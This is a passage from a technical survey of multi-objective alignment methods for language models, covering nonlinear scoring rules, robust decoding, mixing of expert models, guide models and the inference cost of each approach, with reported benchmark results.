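Xiong and Singh replace the $p$-norm problem with a sequence of weighted-sum problems. They first define a target set, which contains all score combinations whose $p$-norm reaches a chosen level. The algorithm then moves the average scores towards this set:

1. Solve the weighted-sum problem for the current weighting, which requires only mixing the single-objective experts.
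2. Estimate the resulting model's average scores, and average them with those from earlier rounds.
3. Find the point in the target set closest to this running average. This step is the projection.
4. Subtract the running average from that point and rescale the differences to sum to 1. The result is the next weighting.

Objectives far below the target therefore get more weight in the next round. Suppose the rule is the minimum, the target level is 0.5, there is no KL penalty, and the first round produces P, which is at (1, 0). The closest point in the target set is (1, 0.5), so the next weighting is (0, 1) and the second round produces Q. The running average is now (0.5, 0.5), which is in the target set. Choosing at random between the two rounds' models for each response achieves these averages.

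Xiong and Singh prove that the average error per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The search needs almost no training once the experts exist, whereas the earlier nonlinear method they cite must retrain whenever the rule's parameters change. Their algorithm can also serve several groups of users who weight the objectives differently, by looking for a consensus or maximising a combined score.

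The method's main limitation is that it optimises average scores, whereas Xiong and Singh introduce the $p$-norm to score a single response. In the example, it therefore chooses P or Q with equal probability and never produces R. It also inherits the errors of next-token mixing, which it uses in every round.

### Robust multi-objective decoding

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, by Son, Bankes and colleagues, applies the minimum rule during generation. Instead of experts, their method, RMOD, uses a frozen reference model and a smaller value network. The value network predicts the score that an unfinished response would get on each objective if the reference model completed it.

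Let $V_m(z)$ be the predicted score on objective $m$ if the next block of text is $z$. For a fixed weighting, the best way to choose the block is to multiply its probability under the reference model by $\exp(\lambda \sum_m w_m V_m(z))$ and rescale, where $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$. Substituting this solution into the game leaves a problem in the weighting alone:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\; \log\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_m w_m V_m(z)\Big)\right].$$

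The function is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. With two objectives, the search only has to find one number. At the solution, all objectives with a positive weight have the same expected score, and any objective with zero weight has an expected score at least as high.

RMOD approximates this solution for each block:

1. Sample 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens from the reference model.
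2. Predict each candidate's final scores with the value network.
3. Start from an even weighting and adjust it in small steps to lower the function above.
4. Append the candidate with the highest weighted sum of predicted scores, then repeat.

The last step loses part of the theoretical benefit. If the candidates were P, Q and R with equal probability, the worst-case weighting would be even. P and Q would then each have a weighted sum of 0.5 and R only 0.4, so RMOD would pick one of the extremes, P or Q. The exact solution would at least choose between those two at random. RMOD can partly compensate in later blocks by shifting weight to the neglected objective, unless the response is already complete.

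The weighting may also be inaccurate. Son and colleagues report that a large $\lambda$ puts most of the weight on the worst objective and a small $\lambda$ leaves the weights nearly even. The exact solution can do the opposite. Suppose two blocks are equally likely, with predicted harmlessness and helpfulness of (1, 0) and (0, 2). Harmlessness then gets all the weight at any $\lambda$ up to about 0.69, but only 71% at $\lambda = 5$ and 69% at $\lambda = 10$. When $\lambda$ is small, the model must stay close to the reference model, so it can't improve the worst objective enough to overtake the other. The reported pattern probably arises because RMOD starts from an even weighting and takes a limited number of steps, which are smaller when $\lambda$ is small.

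### How well RMOD performs

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on 1,024 HH-RLHF prompts with Gemma-2-2B. To measure the win rate, they had GPT-4o score each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the two scores for the reference model's response.

| Method | Worst-case reward | Worst-case win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
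| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | at most 27.7 |
| Same decoding, fixed even weighting | 1.12 | 57.6% | at most 28.1 |
| Model trained to imitate RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| GRPO, even weighting | 0.78 | 54.6% | 336 |
| DPO, even weighting | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.6 |

RMOD has the highest worst-case reward. The fair comparison is with the second row, which uses the same value network and number of candidates. RMOD's worst-case reward is clearly higher than that row's, but their win rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, about one standard error for this sample size. Another baseline generated 16 complete responses, kept the one the reward model rated most helpful, and had a win rate of 58.5% without considering harmlessness.

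Parameter averaging and next-token mixing, each tested at six weightings, had lower worst-case rewards than decoding with a fixed even weighting. But both methods combined experts trained with GRPO, and the GRPO model in the table had moved extremely far from the reference model. If the experts had too, both methods were weak baselines.

On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, safety scored lowest of the five objectives. Decoding with an even weighting sacrificed safety for the other four, while RMOD raised safety and barely lowered the others. When Son and colleagues removed safety, RMOD outperformed the even weighting on all four remaining objectives. This is surprising because exact decoding for the even weighting would have the highest penalised average of the four. Some of RMOD's advantage may therefore come from its changing weighting, which happens to reduce errors in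 the value network or the block-by-block search.

One of their sample responses fits this explanation. When the model was asked about the ugliest part of its body, its response with the even weighting scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. With RMOD, the scores were 1.41 and 1.15. The RMOD response has a higher minimum score but also a higher average.

A third experiment used up to ten human values, such as autonomy and compassion, as objectives. RMOD outperformed even weighting throughout, but the worst score fell for both methods as the number of values grew. Searching for the weighting adds little time, as RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same decoding with fixed weights.

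### Results from training

Developers can also use a nonlinear rule as the reward in ordinary training. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) applied one such rule, smooth Tchebycheff, to each response. They compared nine ways of combining objectives on maths problems, where the aims were accuracy, brevity and clarity. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, smooth Tchebycheff reached a final accuracy of 0.44 in a single run, while the weighted sum averaged 0.36 over three runs. Lu and Jiang's own method, which adjusts the weights of a weighted sum, reached 0.42 with responses a quarter to a third as long as smooth Tchebycheff's. The nonlinear rule had mostly produced a different trade-off, and accuracy still fell by at least 0.10 from its peak.

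The results were more favourable with Qwen3-1.7B, where the weighted sum was the only one of the nine methods that substantially reduced accuracy while improving other objectives. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules, also found a clear benefit from using a nonlinear rule. Averaging the rewards lowered the similarity between the new and original molecules from 0.58 to 0.35, and the nonlinear rule brought it back close to 0.58.

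Other experiments found no benefit. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated running robot and got a hypervolume 19% lower with smooth Tchebycheff than with a weighted sum. However, the paper's formula would reward the objective that is furthest ahead, so this may not be a fair test. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), whose method generates designs, reached the same front quality with four different rules. Tchebycheff also needs more compute in this method, because part of the calculation has to be repeated for each weighting, whereas with a weighted sum the method can combine stored results for any weighting.

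These rules may also be poorly suited to training a single conditioned model. *ParetoSlider* (2026) tried smooth Tchebycheff on an image generator that takes the weighting as input, and suggests that concentrating on the worst objective may interfere with this kind of training.

### Ideal points, scales and control

The Tchebycheff rule needs an ideal point, which is rarely available in reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues use an estimate that moves as training progresses. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) instead rescales each reward to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far, and fixes the ideal point slightly above 1. In both cases, the same weighting can correspond to different trade-offs at different stages of training.

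A wrong estimate of the ideal point can change which response the rule selects. If the estimate in the example were (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), P would have a value of 0.5, R 0.8 and Q 1. The rule would then select the refusal, because no response comes close to the supposed ideal for harmlessness.

The minimum and the $p$-norm need no ideal point, but they need comparable zero points, which reward models trained on comparisons do not have. In the earlier example, adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes the minimum rule's choice from R to Q but does not change the weighted sum's choice. Son and colleagues standardise the rewards for UltraFeedback but describe no such step for HH-RLHF, so which of the two HH-RLHF objectives counts as worse depends partly on the arbitrary zero points of their reward models.

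A single objective can also dominate training. Lu and Jiang show that a small training step changes an objective's average score in proportion to the covariance between its reward and the combined score. Under the minimum rule, if harmlessness is the lower score on nearly every response, the combined score nearly equals the harmlessness score. Helpfulness will then fall if it is negatively correlated with harmlessness, and it can keep falling until it is often the lower of the two. If one reward model gives low scores to almost everything, the other objectives have hardly any influence, which makes the rule particularly vulnerable to a faulty reward model, such as the harmlessness model that favours needless refusals.

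Users may also find these rules harder to control. The minimum rule takes no weighting. The $p$-norm has a weighting and a value of $p$, and changing either can shift the balance. With Tchebycheff, a weighting of (0.8, 0.2) usually lets helpfulness fall four times as far short of its ideal as harmlessness. This is more precise than a weighting in a weighted sum, but it only helps users who know the ideal scores and what a point of reward is worth.

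## What it costs to run several models per query

With the same three experts, next-token mixing had a higher weighted sum than parameter averaging at seven of ten weightings, but it needed about three times as much computation per token. Comparing trade-off fronts doesn't account for this extra computation, although a popular service may use far more computation to answer queries than it did for training.

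### Counting the cost

A language model produces each token with a forward pass, which uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The model also keeps an attention cache, in which every layer stores two lists of numbers, the key and the value, for each earlier token, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step.

Next-token mixing with $M$ objectives needs $M$ forward passes per token, $M$ sets of parameters and $M$ caches, though it can skip any expert with a share of zero. The table lists these requirements for three experts the size of Llama-2-7B, at two bytes per number. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and stores 4,096 numbers in each key and value.

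| | One 7B model | Three full 7B experts | Three adapters on one 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter memory | 14 GB | 42 GB | about 14 GB |
| Cache per token of text | 0.5 MB | 1.5 MB | 1.5 MB |
| Cache for a 2,000-token conversation | 1 GB | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Arithmetic operations per new token | 14 billion | 42 billion | 42 billion |

Ignoring working memory, an 80 GB GPU can hold about 66 such conversations at once with one model, 22 with three adapters, and 12 with three full experts. Many newer models have smaller caches because their attention heads share keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, needs a quarter as much cache per token, but mixing still multiplies that amount by the number of experts.

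Because the experts must also share a vocabulary, a developer can usually mix only models from the same family.

Measured times roughly agree with this count. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on Qwen3-8B, apparently with two objectives. MOD took 0.12 seconds per token, about 2.4 times as long as a retrained model or RiC, which each took 0.05. That is slightly more than the doubling expected from MOD's two passes.

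### What adapters and parallel hardware save

Shi and colleagues acknowledge MOD's memory requirements and suggest either using adapters on a shared base model or spreading the experts over several devices.

Adapters remove nearly all the extra parameter memory. An adapter of rank 8 (the width of its two thin matrices) on Llama-2-7B's queries, keys and values has about 6 million parameters, or 13 MB. However, each expert still needs its own key-value cache, because once an adapter changes the output of one layer, the keys and values in all later layers change too. Each expert also has to process the user's prompt separately.

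Adapters can also reduce waiting time. When a GPU serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading parameters from memory rather than doing arithmetic. If the three experts share a base model, the GPU can read each base parameter once and use it for all three passes, so the response may arrive almost as fast as from one model. This advantage shrinks on a busy server, which already reads the parameters once for dozens of users, and where the two extra passes take up capacity that could have served two other users.

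Placing each expert on its own GPU also shortens the wait, but it uses three GPUs instead of one. The GPUs have to exchange scores for the whole vocabulary for every token, and the next token can't be chosen until the slowest expert finishes.

### Serving users with different weightings

Parameter averaging and conditioned models run one model per response, so their compute per token hardly depends on the number of objectives. They can still be hard to serve. Full-parameter averaging, for example, produces a separate set of parameters for each weighting, so users with different weightings cannot share a batch, and keeping eleven averaged 7B models ready would take 154 GB.

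If the experts are adapters, a server can leave them separate, computing the base model's output for the whole batch and then adding each user's own mixture of the adapters' outputs. Three rank-8 adapters have 0.3% as many parameters as the base model, so this adds little arithmetic, although many small operations can slow a GPU. The same approach works for Panacea and LambdaMix, because only an adapter depends on the weighting. A prompt-conditioned model needs no such mixing because the weighting is part of the text.

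Next-token mixing also handles batches of users with different weightings easily, since every user needs the same experts and the weighting matters only when the system combines the experts' scores. A user can change the weighting halfway through a conversation and keep all the caches, because each expert's cache depends only on the text. An averaged model would have to reprocess the conversation after such a change, and so would a prompt-conditioned model with the weighting at the start of its prompt.

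### Steering a large model with small guides

Another way to reduce computation is to keep one large model frozen and steer it with small guide models. An ordinary reward model is a poor guide because it scores complete responses. It is often inaccurate on unfinished text, and completing the response for every candidate token before scoring it would be very slow.

*GenARM* (2024) uses a small language model, the guide, as the reward model. It defines a response's reward as the guide's log probability of that response. This is a sum over tokens, so the guide can score every possible next token in one forward pass. Training replaces the reward in the usual loss for comparisons with the guide's log probability times a constant.

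With a log probability as the reward, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the exact solution for alignment training becomes a power. For several objectives, GenARM trains one guide $g_m$ for each and chooses the next token $s$ from

$$\pi(s\,|\,x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(s\,|\,x,y_{<t})\prod_{m=1}^{M} g_m(s\,|\,x,y_{<t})^{w_m/\beta}.$$

This method takes one forward pass through the large model and $M$ through small ones. It rescales the probabilities at every token, so it has the same token-level error as next-token mixing.

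MOD also has a small-model variant, for which Shi and colleagues give the formula

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(s\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{small}}(s\,|\,x,y_{<t})}\prod_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(s\,|\,x,y_{<t})^{w_m},$$

where the $\pi_m$ are small experts and $\pi_{\text{small}}$ is the small model before their training. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{small}}$ leaves only the changes that training made, which the method then applies to the large model. It needs one large pass and $M+1$ small ones.

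Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace GenARM's separate guides with a single guide that takes the weighting as input. Its adapter changes a parameter matrix $\theta_0$ to

$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 + s\,\big(B_1 W_1 A_1 + B_2 W_2(w) A_2\big),$$

where $s$ is a constant. The first term in brackets is the same for every user. In the second, a linear layer turns the weighting into a small matrix $W_2$, which is only 4 by 4 in the experiments. At each training step, PARM draws a random weighting, computes the comparison loss for every objective and adds the losses in those proportions. This is the same kind of sum as in DPO loss weighting, so PARM also tends to understate strong preferences.

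PARM needs two forward passes per token whatever the number of objectives, as *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) also notes.

### How well guided models perform

Lin and colleagues ran two safety tests with helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives. They trained on 8,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples and tested 11 weightings. The assistant test added humour as a third objective and used 36 weightings. The third column below, calculated from the formulas, gives the number of parameters each method runs per token.

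| Test | Method | Parameters run | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 7B model | Rewarded soups | 7B | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| | MOD | 14B | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| | GenARM, 7B guides | 21B | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| | PARM, 7B guide | 14B | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| Safety, 65B model | MOD variant, 7B experts | 86B | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| | GenARM, 7B guides | 79B | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| | PARM, 7B guide | 72B | 121.73 | 3.46 |
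| Assistant, 7B model | MOD variant, 1.1B experts | 11.4B | 42.92 | 0.92 |
| | GenARM, 1.1B guides | 10.3B | 44.38 | 0.93 |
| | PARM, 1.1B guide | 8.1B | 82.12 | 1.42 |

PARM leads on both measures in every test. In the first safety test, the guides are as large as the model they steer, so PARM uses as much compute per token as MOD, and GenARM uses 50% more. At equal inference compute, PARM's hypervolume is 26% higher than MOD's at this reference point.

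GenARM has a higher hypervolume than MOD in that test but the lowest mean inner product of the four methods. Its front contains good points, but users often don't get the ones that suit their weighting. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training the guides separately. They also note that GenARM's points cluster and leave gaps.

The methods were not trained quite equally. On the safety task, PARM's guide was trained for two passes through the data, while the other methods' models were trained for one. The DPO experts for MOD and rewarded soups used GenARM's settings. If those included GenARM's loss coefficient of 0.01, the penalty for moving away from the reference model was very weak, which makes experts harder to average or mix. On the assistant task, every method was trained for one pass, and PARM's lead was larger than on the safety task.

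In the first safety test, Lin and colleagues also did not compare PARM with a 7B model trained to follow a weighting itself, which would have taken one pass per token instead of two. They tried Panacea's type of adapter inside the guide and got a hypervolume of 101.81 and an inner product of 1.62. An adapter with only the weighting-dependent term got 104.42 and 2.38, so the part common to all users accounts for a good deal of PARM's advantage.

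*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) changes how the guide uses the weighting. The guide computes one set of features for all users, then scales and shifts them according to the weighting. Training adds a loss that PARM lacks, computed on pairs labelled by the weighted sum of rewards. Xie, Ban and colleagues report hypervolume gains of 18.5% on the safety task and 9.1% when a smaller guide steers a larger model. The scaling and shifting can be merged into the guide's parameters before generation starts, so they add no delay, but the guide still has to run alongside the frozen model.

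### How much time a single guide saves

Lin and colleagues timed the assistant models on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. The predicted times here are based on the assumption that time is proportional to the number of parameters run, with PARM as the baseline.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Seconds for 512 tokens | Relative time | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD variant | 4.59 million | 58.98 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
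| GenARM | 4.59 million | 48.39 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| PARM | 1.53 million | 38.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GenARM's time is very close to the prediction. The MOD variant is somewhat slower than its additional small model would make it, so the implementation probably adds some delay.

Lin and colleagues write that a single guide makes inference $k$ times faster, where $k$ is the number of objectives. With three objectives, their own measurement shows a speed-up of 1.24. The claim is true only of the guides' share of the work, because both methods also have to run the frozen model. If that model has $B$ parameters and each guide has $g$, the expected speed-up is

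$$\frac{B + kg}{B + g}.$$

Using $k$ guides instead of one multiplies the compute per query by a factor that approaches $k$ only when the guides are much larger than the model they steer, which would defeat their purpose. For two 7B guides on a 65B model, the factor is 1.10.

The timings also show that a small guide adds little time. GenARM runs two more guides than PARM and takes 9.4 seconds longer, or 4.7 seconds per guide, so the frozen model alone would take about 34 seconds. PARM adds roughly 14% to that and GenARM 41%, whereas three full 7B experts would add about 200%.

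### Several prompts instead of several models

Some methods need no training but still make several passes. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents MCA, which runs one model with different prompts. Each objective has an expert prompt that asks for high-scoring responses and an adversarial prompt that asks for low-scoring ones. For each candidate token, MCA divides its probability under the expert prompt by its probability under the adversarial prompt, then adds these ratios in proportion to the objectives' weights. It excludes tokens that are much less likely than the top token under the expert prompt, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large by chance.

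To find the prompts, Fu and colleagues generate responses to a few queries, score them with a reward model, and use the best and worst as examples for further responses. After three rounds, another language model writes an instruction that captures the difference between the best and worst responses. The method avoids training but still depends on reward models.

MCA needs two passes per objective, or $M+1$ passes for $M$ objectives if they all share one adversarial prompt, as they do on HH-RLHF. With three objectives and a shared adversarial prompt, it makes four passes, more than MOD does. MCA uses only one set of parameters, but each prompt needs its own cache. The server can store the cache for the instructions once and reuse it for all users.

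MCA produced a front of trade-offs from a model that had not been trained on the objectives and otherwise gave only a single point. Removing the adversarial prompts made the front worse. When Fu and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B towards one objective at a time, helpfulness on HH-RLHF rose from 0.47 to 1.03 and harmlessness from −0.17 to −0.03. For models already trained with PPO on these objectives, helpfulness rose by only 0.18 and harmlessness by 0.03. Extra passes may therefore add little once a model has had alignment training.

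MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, also replaces experts with prompts. At every token, it runs the model once without instructions, once with all the objectives in one prompt, and once with each objective separately. It multiplies the prompted probabilities much as MOD does, but gives more weight to any objective that the response has neglected so far. It then refines the result in 80 small steps, which need no further passes through the model. The table compares MATO with a single prompt that lists all the preferences, using ratings from 1 to 5 for how well responses follow each preference.

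| Objectives | Passes | Seconds per token, in sequence | Seconds per token, in parallel | MATO's rating | Single prompt's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 4.33 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 4.30 | 4.15 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 3.51 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 3.15 | 2.97 |

The single prompt takes 0.06 seconds per token in every case. With ten objectives, running the passes in parallel cuts MATO's time by almost three quarters, but it still computes twelve passes and stores twelve caches. With two objectives, MATO takes at least twice as long as the single prompt, for a gain of 0.02.

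A plain prompt can be a strong baseline in other respects too. When Luo and colleagues varied the weighting of helpfulness and humour on Qwen3-8B, trained methods, including MOD and RiC, produced smooth fronts but generally scored lower than prompting. The prompted model was harder to control, because its points were unevenly spread.

### When saved training outweighs dearer queries

Compared with per-weighting training, mixing saves training but costs more per response. Suppose there are $N$ weightings and $M$ objectives, each model takes $t$ GPU hours to train, and a response from one model takes $c$ GPU hours. Mixing saves $(N-M)t$ in training and adds $(M-1)c$ to each response, so it is cheaper overall until the number of responses reaches

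$$Q^* = \frac{(N-M)\,t}{(M-1)\,c}.$$

For eleven weightings of two objectives, this is $9t/c$. The next table replaces $(M-1)c$ with the extra time MOD took compared with a single model in Luo and colleagues' test. This was 0.07 seconds per token, or 14 seconds for a 200-token response.

| Training method | GPU hours per model | GPU hours saved | Break-even responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, Shi and colleagues | 54 | 486 | 125,000 |
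| RLHF, Lee and colleagues | 9.3 | 83 | 21,000 |
| DPO, Shi and colleagues | 6 | 54 | 14,000 |

These estimates are rough because the training and the timing used different hardware. A server that handled 50 queries at once with little delay could raise the break-even points almost fiftyfold, to between 0.7 and 6 million responses. A service that gives a million responses a day would still pass the highest break-even point within a week. Mixing makes more financial sense for research, small groups of users, and trying out weightings before training a model for the best one.

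Compared with the other methods, mixing usually saves no training to offset its extra compute at inference. Parameter averaging uses the same experts, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, one conditioned model took less training than two experts. Mixing is then worthwhile only if it gives better responses. It does save training when suitable experts already exist and the conditioned model would have to be trained from scratch, but that training takes 9 GPU hours, and mixing uses that much extra compute after about 2,300 responses.

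Guides have better prospects because they save training on the large model. Training an adapter takes roughly twice as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass. If a guide with $g$ parameters replaces the training of a model with $B$ parameters on $D$ tokens, it is cheaper until the system has generated about

$$\frac{2D\,(B-g)}{g}$$

tokens. For a 7B guide on a 65B model, that is 17 times the number of training tokens. With ten million training tokens, roughly the scale of the safety experiment, the guide is cheaper for the first 830,000 responses of 200 tokens. A guide as large as the model it steers saves nothing. Total arithmetic is not the only consideration, however, since a group without enough GPU memory to train a 65B model may still be able to run one.

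### Giving a single model the same compute

If mixing may use three passes per token, a single model should be allowed the same compute. The simplest way to use it is to sample three responses, score them with the reward models and keep the one with the highest weighted sum of scores. The samples can be generated in parallel, share the cache for the prompt and need only one set of language model parameters.

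Choosing the best of even three samples can help a lot. If the weighted sum of rewards is normally distributed across a model's responses to one prompt, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of three averages $0.85\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of two $0.56\sigma$. In Shi and colleagues' three-objective test, MOD led parameter averaging by 0.05 at the even weighting and by at most 0.17 at any other. Choosing the best of three responses from the averaged model would close the smaller gap if $\sigma$ were 0.06, and the larger one if it were 0.2. Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness often differ by more than 0.2 between two responses to the same prompt, so MOD's advantage might well disappear.

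This estimate favours the single model in some ways. Sampling can give a lower average score than always picking the most probable token, as MOD does. Scoring with two reward models the size of GPT-2-large, with about 0.8 billion parameters each, adds nearly a quarter to the computation for each response from a 7B model. More seriously, the final scores would have to come from reward models that were not used in the selection. And if none of the samples is a good compromise, selection cannot produce one.

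The experiments of Shi and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues don't include a baseline in which a single model answers each query several times. The closest comparison comes from the tests of RMOD, where picking the most helpful of 16 complete responses had a worst-case win rate only 0.6 percentage points below RMOD's. Picking for both helpfulness and harmlessness might have done better than RMOD.

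A developer could also spend the extra compute on a larger model. Two 7B experts need about as much arithmetic per token as one conditioned 14B model, and their two caches may well take more memory than the larger model's one. Larger models usually write better responses at every weighting, so researchers should compare a mixture of two small experts with one larger model as well as with a single model of the experts' size.
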